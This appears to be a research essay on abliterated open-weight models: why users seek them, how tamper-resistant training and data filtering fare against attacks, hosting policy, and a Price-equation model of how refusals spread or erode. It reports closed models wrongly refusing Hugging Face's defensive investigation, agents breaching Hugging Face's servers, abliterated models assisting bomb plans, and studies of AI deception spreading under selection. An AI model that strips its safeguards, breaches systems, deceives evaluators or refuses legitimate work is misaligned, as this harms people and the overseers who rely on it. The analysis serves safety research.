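The study suggests that open models appeal to these users partly because content filters restrict them less. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure refusals. Users may also choose open models because they can be cheaper, or because some developers trained theirs to stay in character. Nearly all of the open models on OpenRouter were versions that developers had published themselves, so users were mostly moving to other developers' models, not to models whose refusals somebody had removed.

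The researchers, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, did not see the conversations. They relied on an automatic classifier that labelled about 0.25 per cent of requests, and their role-play category includes all adult content. OpenRouter's records also exclude models that people run themselves. People who want privacy have a good reason to run their own models, so the figures may understate role-play with uncensored models.

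### The reasons people give

People who make or use uncensored models also mention privacy, security work, professional needs and objections to the developers' rules. Privacy is a reason to run an open model at home, but not to choose an uncensored one, because the original runs just as privately on the same computer. Some people may still want both privacy and fewer refusals, so they can ask about things they would not type into a company's website.

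Security testers have a more specific need, because they have to reproduce attacks to defend against them. According to SC Media, the hosting service Abliteration.ai sells its models for offensive cyber operations and for testing AI agents, and its co-founder says that defenders need to model bad actors. In the NPR story that WXXI News carried, Samuel Hunter of the counterterrorism research centre NCITE said that police forces could also use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

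Professionals can also run into refusals in lawful work, as the Swiss court did when it tried to translate its own rulings. Nurses could have the same problem when they ask about a fatal dose, because a poisoner might ask much the same question. These users might be equally happy with an original model that recognised their requests as legitimate, since they don't necessarily object to the developer's values.

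Others object to the developer's authority itself. Weidmann, the maker of Heretic, told NPR that he finds it intellectually stifling for a very small group of companies to decide what is acceptable. He also argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. His reasons would apply even if a model never refused him, so they are closer to a choice about values than the court's reasons are.

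Some people want uncensored models so they can do harm. The NPR story describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, one member wanted help with scam calls and another recommended Heretic. Hunter worries less about the information these models give than about the encouragement, because some abliterated models respond cheerfully to a plan to build a bomb and could push an isolated person further. A critic cited by SC Media compares such models to sociopaths, which fits the evidence that they often still recognise harm while helping to cause it.

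Nobody knows how much of the demand for uncensored models comes from misuse, because the only reported cases are those that researchers or journalists happened to find. Legitimate users also have more reason than criminals to say publicly why they use these models.

Some people use an uncensored model because a programmer chose it for them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use such a model, recommend one or select one by default. Users may have chosen these applications for their price or features without comparing them with ones that refuse more.

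### Buyers who prefer safeguards

Users can also have reasons to choose models that refuse. A company that offers a chatbot to the public risks embarrassment or legal trouble if the chatbot helps a customer do something dangerous. Apple and Google bar pornographic apps from their app stores, so the maker of a companion app has a reason to choose a model that declines explicit requests. But either company could instead use an uncensored model with a separate filter, so businesses may want safeguards without caring whether they come from the model's developer.

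Kireyev notes that refusals can also drive customers away from the same companies' consumer apps, and that these companies often can use a model only through its provider and cannot adjust it. An app maker might therefore want a model that refuses only the few requests likely to cause a scandal.

People often choose strict models, but market share alone doesn't show that strictness is the reason. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, to model how people choose between models. Closed models refused more than open ones, but they also gave better answers and held larger market shares. On OpenRouter, closed models handled most programming, which grew from about 11 per cent of all tokens in early 2025 to more than half late in the year. Customers can choose a model for its quality and get its developer's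 values with it, even if they would happily do without them.

Hosting firms influence which models people use by deciding which ones to offer. Hugging Face removed one model whose maker had marketed it for cyberattacks, according to Stokel-Walker, but left many similar ones in place. Lin and colleagues found that the site had put a warning label on 16.5 per cent of the uncensored models on their list. Removing a model reduces its spread whatever users think of its values, but a label may deter some users and help others find an uncensored model.

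Some choices of model are based on ratings by AI models rather than people. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that AI models acting as judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did, but found no such difference for technical refusals. A business that uses AI judges to compare models could therefore pick one that refuses more than its customers would like.

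Different buyers may also favour different values. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* argues that consumers reward usefulness and flattery, while armies reward effectiveness and extreme obedience. The post doesn't measure either kind of demand. If it is right, military buyers would disfavour refusals for a different reason from role-play users, because an army wants a model to follow its orders, not to speak freely with everyone.

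### One trend or several niches

A single overall trend against refusals would require most users to meet them often enough to change models. Pasch's figures suggest that most do not. Ethical refusals made up 2.7 per cent of the answers in his data, and each reduced a model's chance of winning by about 37 points. Spread over all requests, that comes to

0.027 × 37 ≈ 1 percentage point.

A fairly small improvement in a model's other answers could offset this loss. A user who had half of their requests refused would lose over 18 points on average, which few improvements elsewhere could make up. The calculation assumes that every refusal causes the same loss, which is unlikely, but the difference between the two users is large enough that considerable error would not eliminate it.

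Kireyev and Vitorino describe a market that fits this pattern. Closed models refuse risky requests, which lets weaker open models compete for those requests. The researchers calculate that if every model had to follow the same moderation policy, open models would lose this advantage and closed models could take a larger share of the market.

The evidence therefore suggests that models that rarely refuse have an advantage in role-play and some security work, while models with safeguards suit many public services. Most other users probably choose mainly by quality, price and convenience. Demand for each kind of model may shift as developers change their rules. If closed models began to allow more adult fiction, for example, some role-play users would have less reason to go elsewhere.

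In niches that favour uncensored models, users seem to choose models mainly to avoid refusals, and much less for any particular set of values. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment disliked refusals that expressed no moral view, and Chatbot Arena's voters largely tolerated moral reservations when the model still helped. Weidmann's objections show that some people care who sets a model's values, but not how many.

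Users who only want to avoid refusals have no reason to reject an abliterated model over the other values it keeps from its parent, so those values can keep spreading along with its capability. Testing whether users also choose models for these other values would require comparing two models that are equally capable and refuse equally rarely but differ in, say, their answers about Taiwan.

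## What developers and hosts do to keep safeguards attached

Some users look for models that never refuse, so developers cannot rely on user demand to keep refusals in place. Developers can make refusals harder to remove, leave dangerous knowledge out of the model so that less depends on refusals, or keep the weights private. Model hubs can limit the spread of altered copies.

In the population model, tamper-resistant training should lower r, the rate at which people separate capability from the developer's refusals. Filtering the pretraining data removes some of the capability itself. Withholding the weights stops outsiders from editing them. A hub that deletes altered models leaves r unchanged but makes those models rarer.

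### Training that makes refusals costly to remove

Ordinary safety training adjusts a model until it refuses harmful requests, without considering what happens when somebody trains it further. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on a temporary copy of the model, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the next attack will achieve less. In outline, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

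L_ordinary(θ) + λ × L_harm(attack(θ)),

averaged over many simulated attacks. L_ordinary is the model's error on ordinary tasks, L_harm measures the harm in its answers after an attack, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Tamper-resistant training, such as the method called TAR, aims to limit how often a model gives harmful answers after an attack, while preserving its abilities. By that standard, a model that gives harmful answers to 5 per cent of dangerous requests on release and 40 per cent after an attack would be better than an about equally able model that gives them to 2 per cent on release and 85 per cent after an attack. The second model would be the better result of ordinary safety training, which aims for a low rate on release.

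Circuit breaking acts on a model's activations. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train small additions to the weights at several layers. They do this to keep activations on harmless text the same and to turn activations on harmful text at right angles to their original direction, which scrambles the model's processing of that text. Developers can combine this with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to provoke harmful output and trains the model to behave well anyway. O'Brien and colleagues consider the combination similar to TAR, but with a different kind of simulated attacker.

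These defences have done worse in independent tests than in the papers that introduced them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams tried to break them, the best held for only several hundred training steps. A step usually uses several examples, so the gap may be narrower than these figures suggest.

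For *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 with an added defence. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it was. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, the highest harmfulness score can come from a model that has lost much of its ability. One Qwen model's knowledge score fell from 59 to 18 per cent when the researchers maximised harmfulness alone.

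Even with the condition, the worst attack on each of the 21 models scored above 0.74. The published TAR model did slightly better than undefended Llama, whose worst score was 0.12 higher, but its knowledge score before any attack was only about 18 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for the original. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

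The researchers themselves then applied seven defences to three models. Two cut Llama's knowledge score to below 10 per cent and still left it harmful after attacks. Four others hardly changed the average result of malicious attacks on the two assistant models. The researchers' own version of TAR lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

A defence that stops most attackers may still fail to keep refusals attached, because one successful attacker can publish the result for everybody. If n people try independently and each has a probability q of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

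1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each attacker independently has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a defence, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent with 100 attackers and over 99 per cent with 500. A defence therefore has to be nearly perfect, or take so many resources to break that hardly anybody tries.

When someone accidentally weakens a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for another purpose, the damage affects only their own copy. If a defence cut the share of fine-tunes that lose their safeguards from 40 to 10 per cent, 300 more out of every 1,000 would keep them.

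Some of the better results in *TamperBench* concern milder changes of this kind. After fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama had an average harmfulness score of 0.26 with a defence called CRL and 0.35 without it. Against a deliberately weak attack, in which only 2 per cent of the training examples were harmful, tuning the settings of another defence, Booster, helped to reduce the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only to 0.41 on a Llama model. Booster made little difference against a full-strength attack. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be more useful for preserving safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning than for stopping people from deliberately removing them.

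*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compared five pairs of older and newer releases in November 2026 and found that refusals were not uniformly harder to remove from the newer models.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Developers can also rely less on refusals by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. If a model never learned how to make a biological weapon, removing its refusals exposes much less. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

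The filtering started with a list of key terms that an AI model had drawn from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Over 90 per cent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed automatically. In the full procedure, a small classifier then screened the rest, so that an ordinary biology text wasn't removed just because it mentioned a pathogen. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train a model.

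The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught. It removed 8.4 per cent of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage with more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0 per cent of documents there.

The researchers measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of these questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of general abilities.

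The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of existing post-training defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text also failed to restore the filtered-out knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

Dombrowski and colleagues use a rough measure of how much a model would help an attacker. A large model without its refusals scores about 0.81. If filtering left it able only to guess, it would score 0.24 at the same compliance rate, all from lucky guesses.

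Filtering pretraining data should also withstand merging better than refusal training does. Blending an assistant with its pretrained version can weaken safety training, but if the data was filtered, the pretrained version lacks the dangerous knowledge too. Someone who wanted to restore that knowledge by merging would usually need a closely related model that had already learned it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have not studied merging as an attack on tamper-resistant models.

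A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example in a scientific paper. This may help an attacker less than it appears, because a person who can find the paper can also read it. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such information, but none of the defences worked when the researchers both supplied the information and fine-tuned the models.

Ten thousand steps is also not much training. Casper and colleagues estimate that attacks of this length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Good training material may be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But nobody knows how much an attacker would have to spend on it to restore truly dangerous knowledge.

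Results also vary with the subject and how developers filter. Casper and colleagues cite one attempt that was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss and another that failed on a narrow scientific topic. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. In biology, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately incorrect texts and found no compelling evidence of an improvement over filtering alone.

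Filtering works less well for values than for facts. Other teams removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. Filtering can therefore limit the dangerous knowledge a model provides after losing its refusals, but it probably can't make the model's honesty or political positions permanent. An abliterated version of a filtered model would still agree to help with a biological weapon, but would be less capable of helping.

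### Withholding weights and releasing them in stages

A developer who never publishes a model's weights keeps outsiders from editing them directly and can still correct mistakes after release. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with the larger version of gpt-oss, because people already had their own copies. Casper and colleagues report that this model had over 3 million downloads a month.

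Developers can also delay that loss of control by releasing a model in stages. They might let a small group test it, then open it to the public through an online service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. At each stage they can look for unexpected uses, strengthen the safeguards or cancel the release. Abliterated versions of popular models usually appear less than three days after the weights are published, according to *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, an October 2026 CBS News story about a report by the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism. Staged release therefore helps only if developers use the earlier stages to find out what a model would do without its refusals.

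Few developers seem to test their open models with harmful fine-tuning before release. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer has reported doing so. Testing only the finished assistant misses the risk from the modified versions that many people will use instead.

Casper and colleagues also discuss ways to share part of a model without giving it away completely:

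- A developer can keep some of the layers on its own servers while users run the rest. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if they are few.
- A developer can tie the model to approved hardware, which many smaller organisations could not afford.
- A developer can encrypt the model so that it runs only on inputs the developer has also encrypted. Current systems manage this only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than even a small modern language model has.

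None of these arrangements is a full open release, because users cannot run the whole model independently. They also protect only one developer's model. If a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model, people can remove that model's refusals instead. Each such release also changes which models people use.

### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Once an altered model exists, the hubs make the main decision about its public distribution. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Hugging Face Content Policy* that uploaders must reduce the risk of misuse before they publish anything that others could use to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and users can complain about its decisions.

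According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's policy dates from April 2025 and also bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas says Hugging Face can also act case by case on content outside the listed categories.

These rules are hard to apply to an abliterated model. The person who edits it usually changes which requests it will accept, without designing it for any particular purpose. The same model may translate a criminal judgment for one user and write malicious code for another. The ban on hacking content depends largely on intent, and often the only public evidence of intent is the model's description.

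Stokel-Walker reports a removal that is consistent with enforcement based on such descriptions. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an abliterated version of GLM-5.3 whose name gave its purpose as offensive cyber operations. In November, the same maker still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 with no such purpose in its name, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face left up several models that other makers advertised for offensive uses, and did not answer questions about why it had removed only one. A single removal is too little evidence to establish the company's rule, but if descriptions decide what gets removed, a maker can comply by renaming a model without changing its weights.

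The duty concerning terrorist material could apply much more widely. Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models with requests that somebody planning an attack might make, and every abliterated model failed. The smallest Llama 3.1 fell from 97 to about 3 on the organisation's 100-point safety scale after abliteration. Read literally, the policy could require anyone who uploads an abliterated model to add some protection first. However, the test measures whether a model supplies what the user asked for, not whether anybody could carry out an attack with the answer.

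Yacine Jernite, who leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, told CBS News that the company regularly acts on content that breaks its policy, but that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful". Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasises consent, including people's consent to how others represent them. This principle clearly applies to a model that makes fake images of a real person, but much less clearly to a text model that no longer refuses requests.

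Moderators also have many repositories to review. In September 2026, Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 on Hugging Face that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. This is far more than earlier counts found, probably in part because the definition was broader.

Even if one hub consistently removed these models, that would not eliminate them. Civitai, a site for image models, deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people after it changed its policy in May 2025. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that some of these later reappeared on Hugging Face. Weidmann, the maker of Heretic, told NPR he is working to keep the tool available if hubs start to remove abliterated models, WXXI News reports.

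Taking down uncensored models can still reduce their use. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering uncensored models to everyone. A few accounts receive most downloads of these models, so removing those accounts would affect many casual users at first, even if other accounts later replaced them.

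### Lawmakers and the people who modify models

American lawmakers began taking an interest in abliterated models in 2026. In late April, members of the House of Representatives attended a demonstration by NCITE, the counterterrorism research centre. The models are openly available on Hugging Face, but according to WXXI News, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available the software was on "kind of the black market".

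Developers and hubs already impose some rules on people who modify models. A licence such as Google's for Gemma can extend its restrictions to derivatives, although uploaders often drop them. A hub's policy covers only altered models published there, so it does not apply to somebody who edits a model at home and never shares it. Licence terms are also hard to enforce against that person.

Tech Against Terrorism wants public repositories to ban models stripped of their safeguards. It also wants developers to make their models harder to abliterate before releasing them, and it wants governments and developers to fund independent tests. It does not call for an end to open-weight models.

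A ban on publication would be the easiest of these to apply, because hubs can already remove files. But it would require a definition of a stripped model, and one based on refusal rates could include pretrained models that never learned to refuse. The results in *TamperBench* suggest that a requirement for stronger safeguards would be hard to meet. One defended model had been trained to withstand the removal of its refusal signal, but other attacks still made it comply.

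### Whether people should be free to modify models

Research is one reason not to restrict modification. Outsiders can study an open model's internal workings and test its safeguards without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues cite the release of DeepSeek's R1, which allowed independent safety research on a model close in capability to the best systems. Researchers also discovered the refusal direction by working on open models, and others, such as Ko and Fafuła, needed altered models to learn which other dispositions survive abliteration. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about abliterated models.

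Other people object to limits because they want control over their own tools. Weidmann calls safety training censorship and told Stokel-Walker that removing it turns a model into "an answering machine". Hugging Face argues in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that open development decentralises power and lets people build AI that reflects their own needs and values, but acknowledges that openness also means less control over risk.

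Model refusals can also obstruct defensive work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, advanced closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate because they mistook the inquiry for an attempted attack. Investigators used Chinese open-weight models instead, Jernite told CBS News. The incident strongly supports access to open models and more accurate refusals, but it offers weaker support for abliteration because CBS did not report that anyone had altered the Chinese models.

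Supporters of limits reply that public distribution gives altered models to people who could not have made them, which matters more as open models improve. But Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it studied, apart from one extremist chatbot. Its results show what the models will do when asked, not how often people have used them to cause harm.

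Making refusals depend on a user's purpose is an imperfect compromise because a model cannot easily check what users say about themselves. One open-weight model helped Tech Against Terrorism's testers more than seven times as often when they claimed to be researchers as when they claimed to be terrorists. Honest researchers may therefore not need an altered model, but attackers can falsely make the same claim.

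Filtering offers a better compromise where dangerous knowledge is narrow. A developer could leave weapons-related biology out of a model and still let users change its refusals. The Swiss court could still translate its rulings, and a person with bad intentions would gain less from the same edit. Some biologists would lose useful knowledge, especially if the filter also removed harmless documents. Filtering is much harder to apply to cybersecurity, because a model without the skills to attack a server might not have been able to help Hugging Face investigate the attack on its own server.

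## A simple model of selection on values

A developer's refusals can become rarer because people prefer models without them, or because people keep removing them even though this doesn't affect a model's popularity. Counts of uncensored models don't distinguish these causes. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price devised in the early 1970s, separates them by splitting any change in the average value of a trait in a population into a part due to which parents have the most offspring and a part due to differences between parents and their offspring.

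### The Price equation

Give each model a score z for some trait, such as how reliably it refuses harmful requests. A model's fitness, w, is the number of derivatives it has in the next round, and w̄ is the average fitness of all the models. The ratio w/w̄ is the model's relative fitness, which equals 1 for a model of average popularity. Let Δz be the average score of a model's derivatives minus the model's own score. Then

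change in mean z = Cov(w/w̄, z) + mean of [(w/w̄) × Δz].

The covariance is positive if high-scoring models tend to have more derivatives. The other term, the transmission change, is the average difference in score between parent and derivative, with more weight given to parents that have more derivatives. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the equation by treating reproduction as two steps. Selection first changes how common each type of model is while every type keeps its score, and copying then changes the scores.

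Suppose a hub has two parent models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal score | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Derivatives | 6 | 2 |
| Relative fitness | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average score of its derivatives | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The parents' mean score is 0.75. The average of 1.5 × 1.0 and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.875, so the covariance is 0.875 − 0.75 = +0.125. The transmission change is the average of 1.5 × (−0.3) and 0.5 × (−0.1), which is −0.25. Together, these two terms lower the mean score to 0.625, so refusals weaken even though the model that refuses more has three times as many derivatives.

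If each model had four derivatives, the covariance would be zero and the mean would still fall by 0.2. Values can therefore erode through transmission alone, even if nobody prefers models that lack them. Uncensoring is a transmission change because somebody alters a trait between parent and derivative, as uploaders do when they replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one. The altered model's later popularity is part of the covariance.

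### Popularity due to capability and popularity due to values

A positive covariance doesn't show that users like a trait, because the trait may just be common among capable models. The linkage measure D makes this precise, because it is exactly the covariance between capability (A) and the developer's values (B), with each scored 1 if present and 0 if absent. Suppose capability adds b_A to a model's relative fitness and the values add b_B. Then

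Cov(w/w̄, B) = b_A D + b_B p(B)[1 − p(B)].

The part with D is hitch-hiking, and the part with b_B is selection on values, with capability held equal.

Suppose half of all models carry the values, capability adds 0.4 to relative fitness, and users mildly dislike the values, so that b_B is −0.1. When linkage is at its maximum of 0.25, the covariance is 0.100 − 0.025 = +0.075, so the share of models carrying the values rises by 7.5 percentage points in a round despite the dislike. If linkage falls to 0.05, the covariance becomes 0.020 − 0.025 = −0.005, and the same dislike makes the share fall.

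When linkage is complete, every capable model has the values and no other model does, so b_A and b_B cannot be estimated separately from popularity data. An uncensored copy that is as capable as its parent makes separate estimates possible, provided the two models are equally easy to find and use.

### A model of uncensored use

The following model applies these ideas to refusals. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It tracks shares of use instead of numbers of uploads, and a round can be any fixed period, such as three months. It has four quantities:

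- q is the share of all use that goes to uncensored models.
- s is their advantage. If s is 0.5, their use grows by 50 per cent in a round relative to the use of other models.
- u is the share of other use that people convert in a round, for example when an app maker replaces the model behind an app with its uncensored copy.
- m is the share of all use that moves to new releases, which still carry their developers' values.

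Selection acts first. Uncensored use grows from q to q(1 + s), while other use stays at 1 − q. The total is now 1 + sq, so the uncensored share is

q₁ = q(1 + s) / (1 + sq).

People then convert a share u of the remaining use:

q₂ = q₁ + u(1 − q₁).

Finally, new releases take over a share m of all use:

q′ = (1 − m)q₂.

With q = 0.1, s = 0.5, u = 0.02 and m = 0.2, selection raises the uncensored share from 0.1 to 0.143. Conversion raises it to 0.160, and new releases then reduce it to 0.128. In the Price equation, the increase of 0.043 from selection is the covariance term, and the increase of 0.017 from conversion is the transmission term. New releases need a separate term because they have no parent in the population. Geneticists treat such arrivals as migration.

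Without conversion (u = 0), two results follow. While uncensored use is rare, 1 + sq is close to 1, so each round multiplies q by about (1 − m)(1 + s). Uncensored use grows only if this product is greater than 1, which means that

s > m / (1 − m).

Uncensored models need an advantage of more than 25 per cent to spread if new releases take a fifth of all use in each round, and more than 100 per cent if new releases take half.

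Once uncensored models do spread, their growth slows, because they increasingly compete with one another. Their share stops changing when q′ equals q, which requires 1 + sq = (1 − m)(1 + s). Solving for q gives

q = [(1 − m)(1 + s) − 1] / s.

For s = 0.5 and m = 0.2, this is (1.2 − 1)/0.5 = 0.4, so uncensored models settle at 40 per cent of use. The table gives the final share for other values.

| Use taken over by new releases each round (m) | Advantage of 0.5, no conversion | Advantage of 0.5, 2% conversion | No advantage, 2% conversion |
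|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 71% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 44% | 7% |
| 30% | 10% | 21% | 4% |
| 40% | 0% | 8% | 3% |

The last column shows the effect of conversion alone. In it, users have no preference between the two kinds of model, but some use is always uncensored because people keep converting models. If developers stopped publishing new models, the share of use that still carried their refusals would fall by 2 per cent in each round and drop below half after 35 rounds.

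Uncensored models can persist even if users prefer models that refuse. Suppose there are no new releases, uncensored models have a disadvantage of 10 per cent (s = −0.1), and in each round people convert 2 per cent of all other use to uncensored models. The uncensored share settles where conversion replaces what selection removes, at 0.02/0.1, or 20 per cent. Harmful mutations persist for the same reason, and geneticists call this mutation–selection balance.

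### When new releases restore linkage

In this model, frequent releases restore the link between capability and developers' values. They can also do more to keep refusals in use than preventing conversion. When the advantage is 0.5, conversion is 2 per cent and replacement is 20 per cent, a perfect defence against conversion would lower the final uncensored share from 44 to 40 per cent, while raising replacement to 30 per cent instead would lower it to 21 per cent. This comparison depends on the numbers chosen, and a defence would matter more if conversion were faster.

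It also depends on users of uncensored models moving to new releases in their original form. They may instead wait for an uncensored copy, and the wait can be under 90 minutes, as the maker of Heretic says it was for Gemma 4. If a share k of the people who move to a new release use an uncensored copy from the start, the last step becomes

q′ = (1 − m)q₂ + mk.

In the worked example, k = 0.1 would raise the final figure from 0.128 to 0.148. At k = 0.16, new releases would not reduce uncensored use. Rapid abliteration therefore weakens the effect of frequent releases, even if each new model has strong refusals at release.

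New releases may also restore a different developer's values. Someone who replaces an uncensored Llama with Alibaba's latest Qwen gets a model that refuses again, but its refusals and political positions come from Alibaba's training and data instead of Meta's. In the selection model, this counts as a return to developers' values, although it does not restore Meta's.

A single value of s can also be misleading, because role-players dislike refusals more than most users do. Suppose that a tenth of all use is role-play, where uncensored models have an advantage of 0.5, and that they have no advantage elsewhere. Their average advantage is then 0.05. With 20 per cent replacement and no conversion, this is far below the threshold of 0.25, so the model predicts that uncensored use will disappear. But if role-players choose separately from everyone else, uncensored models settle at 40 per cent of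 role-play, or 4 per cent of all use.

### Which quantities are known

The available studies don't directly measure any of the model's four quantities. The closest figures for q are rough shares of Hugging Face downloads, which range from 2 to 8 per cent depending on the definition, but downloads are a poor guide to usage.

For s, there is evidence that refusals lose votes and sometimes drive users away, but no estimate of how much faster uncensored use grows as a result. Counts of new uncensored models bear on u, but they don't measure how much existing use people convert. Records from a service such as OpenRouter could show how quickly users move to new releases, which would give m for that service. They would be less informative about people who run models on their own computers.

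Knowing q alone would not be enough to work out the other parameters. With 20 per cent replacement, a steady uncensored share of 7 per cent could mean that users have no preference and people convert 2 per cent of other use in each round, or that nobody converts anything and uncensored models have a 28 per cent advantage. The two cases need different responses, because tamper-resistant training reduces conversion but does not change what users want.

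To separate them, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and record whether each user chose an uncensored model or someone else substituted one.

### Two models of selection for deception

Other researchers have used similar mathematics to ask whether selection will make AI systems deceptive. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that it would. His argument was mostly verbal, and Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models he could have used. Two papers from April 2026 offer such models.

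Harris considers AI systems that design their own successors. A system's fitness is the amount of computing power that people give its descendants. A successor can be very different from its parent, so fitness is not guaranteed to rise. In the simplest counterexample, each system designs a single successor that is worse than itself.

Fitness does rise if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever produces more copies of itself. Locked copies preserve the fitness a line has already reached, and the population's average fitness then approaches the highest level that any line can reach.

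Harris then supposes that people reward a system both for real capability and for deceiving them about it. The two contributions add up to the system's fitness and evolve independently. Under the same conditions, both rise to their maximum in the long run, even if the reward for deception is small. If capability contributes 10 and deception adds 0.1, the deceptive system gains 1 per cent on an equally capable honest one in each round. If the two start in equal numbers, the deceptive system would outnumber the honest one by about 145 to 1 after 500 rounds.

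This result depends on capability and deception being fully separable. If the deceptive system's capability were only 9.8, its total fitness would be 9.9, and the honest system would win. Users may similarly reward both skill and compliance, but an edit that removes refusals and also damages a model's arithmetic, as one did in Yi, may not increase the model's total fitness.

Open models nearly meet the condition about locked copies, because people can keep using and sharing an old file unchanged. They fit Harris's model poorly in other ways. It excludes merging and the reuse of parts of earlier systems, and it assumes that AI systems design their successors, whereas people make most of the important choices about open models.

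Harris suggests rewarding AI systems for their results on objective tasks instead of relying on human judgement, which the systems could manipulate. He accepts that systems might still find ways to score well without being useful. Rewarding these results also gives no weight to values the tasks don't measure, as when merges are chosen only by their mathematics scores.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) describes a simulation in which harmful traits can spread without being rewarded directly. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Every belief has a signal, which determines how well it does on an alignment test, and a true value, which is its effect on the world. Only the signal affects which models reproduce. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

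In the basic version, signals and true values follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π,

which is 25 per cent if the test is unrelated to true value (ρ = 0) and about 10 per cent if ρ is 0.8. At ρ = 0, selection raised the average share to 35 per cent. It removed beliefs with negative signals, whether they were good or bad, so deceptive beliefs made up more of what remained. With a perfect test (ρ = 1), no deceptive beliefs survived.

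Eicher also drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When a tenth came from the deceptive cluster, 32 per cent of beliefs were deceptive at the end. The increase is probably smaller than it looks, because some beliefs from the neutral cluster also have a positive signal and a negative true value, so they count as deceptive from the start.

Making the evaluators better at detecting true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered the models' test scores. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs, when done alone, reduced average true value. Combining both measures with random mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value without significantly changing test scores. Eicher did not try the measures in pairs, so the simulations don't show whether all three were necessary.

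The two papers illustrate different parts of the covariance. In Harris's model, people reward deception itself, so b_B is positive. In Eicher's basic simulation, true value doesn't directly affect reproduction, so b_B is zero and harmful beliefs spread only through their association with good test results. Eicher also suggests that beliefs with weak signals can spread because they are linked to similar beliefs that do well on the test.

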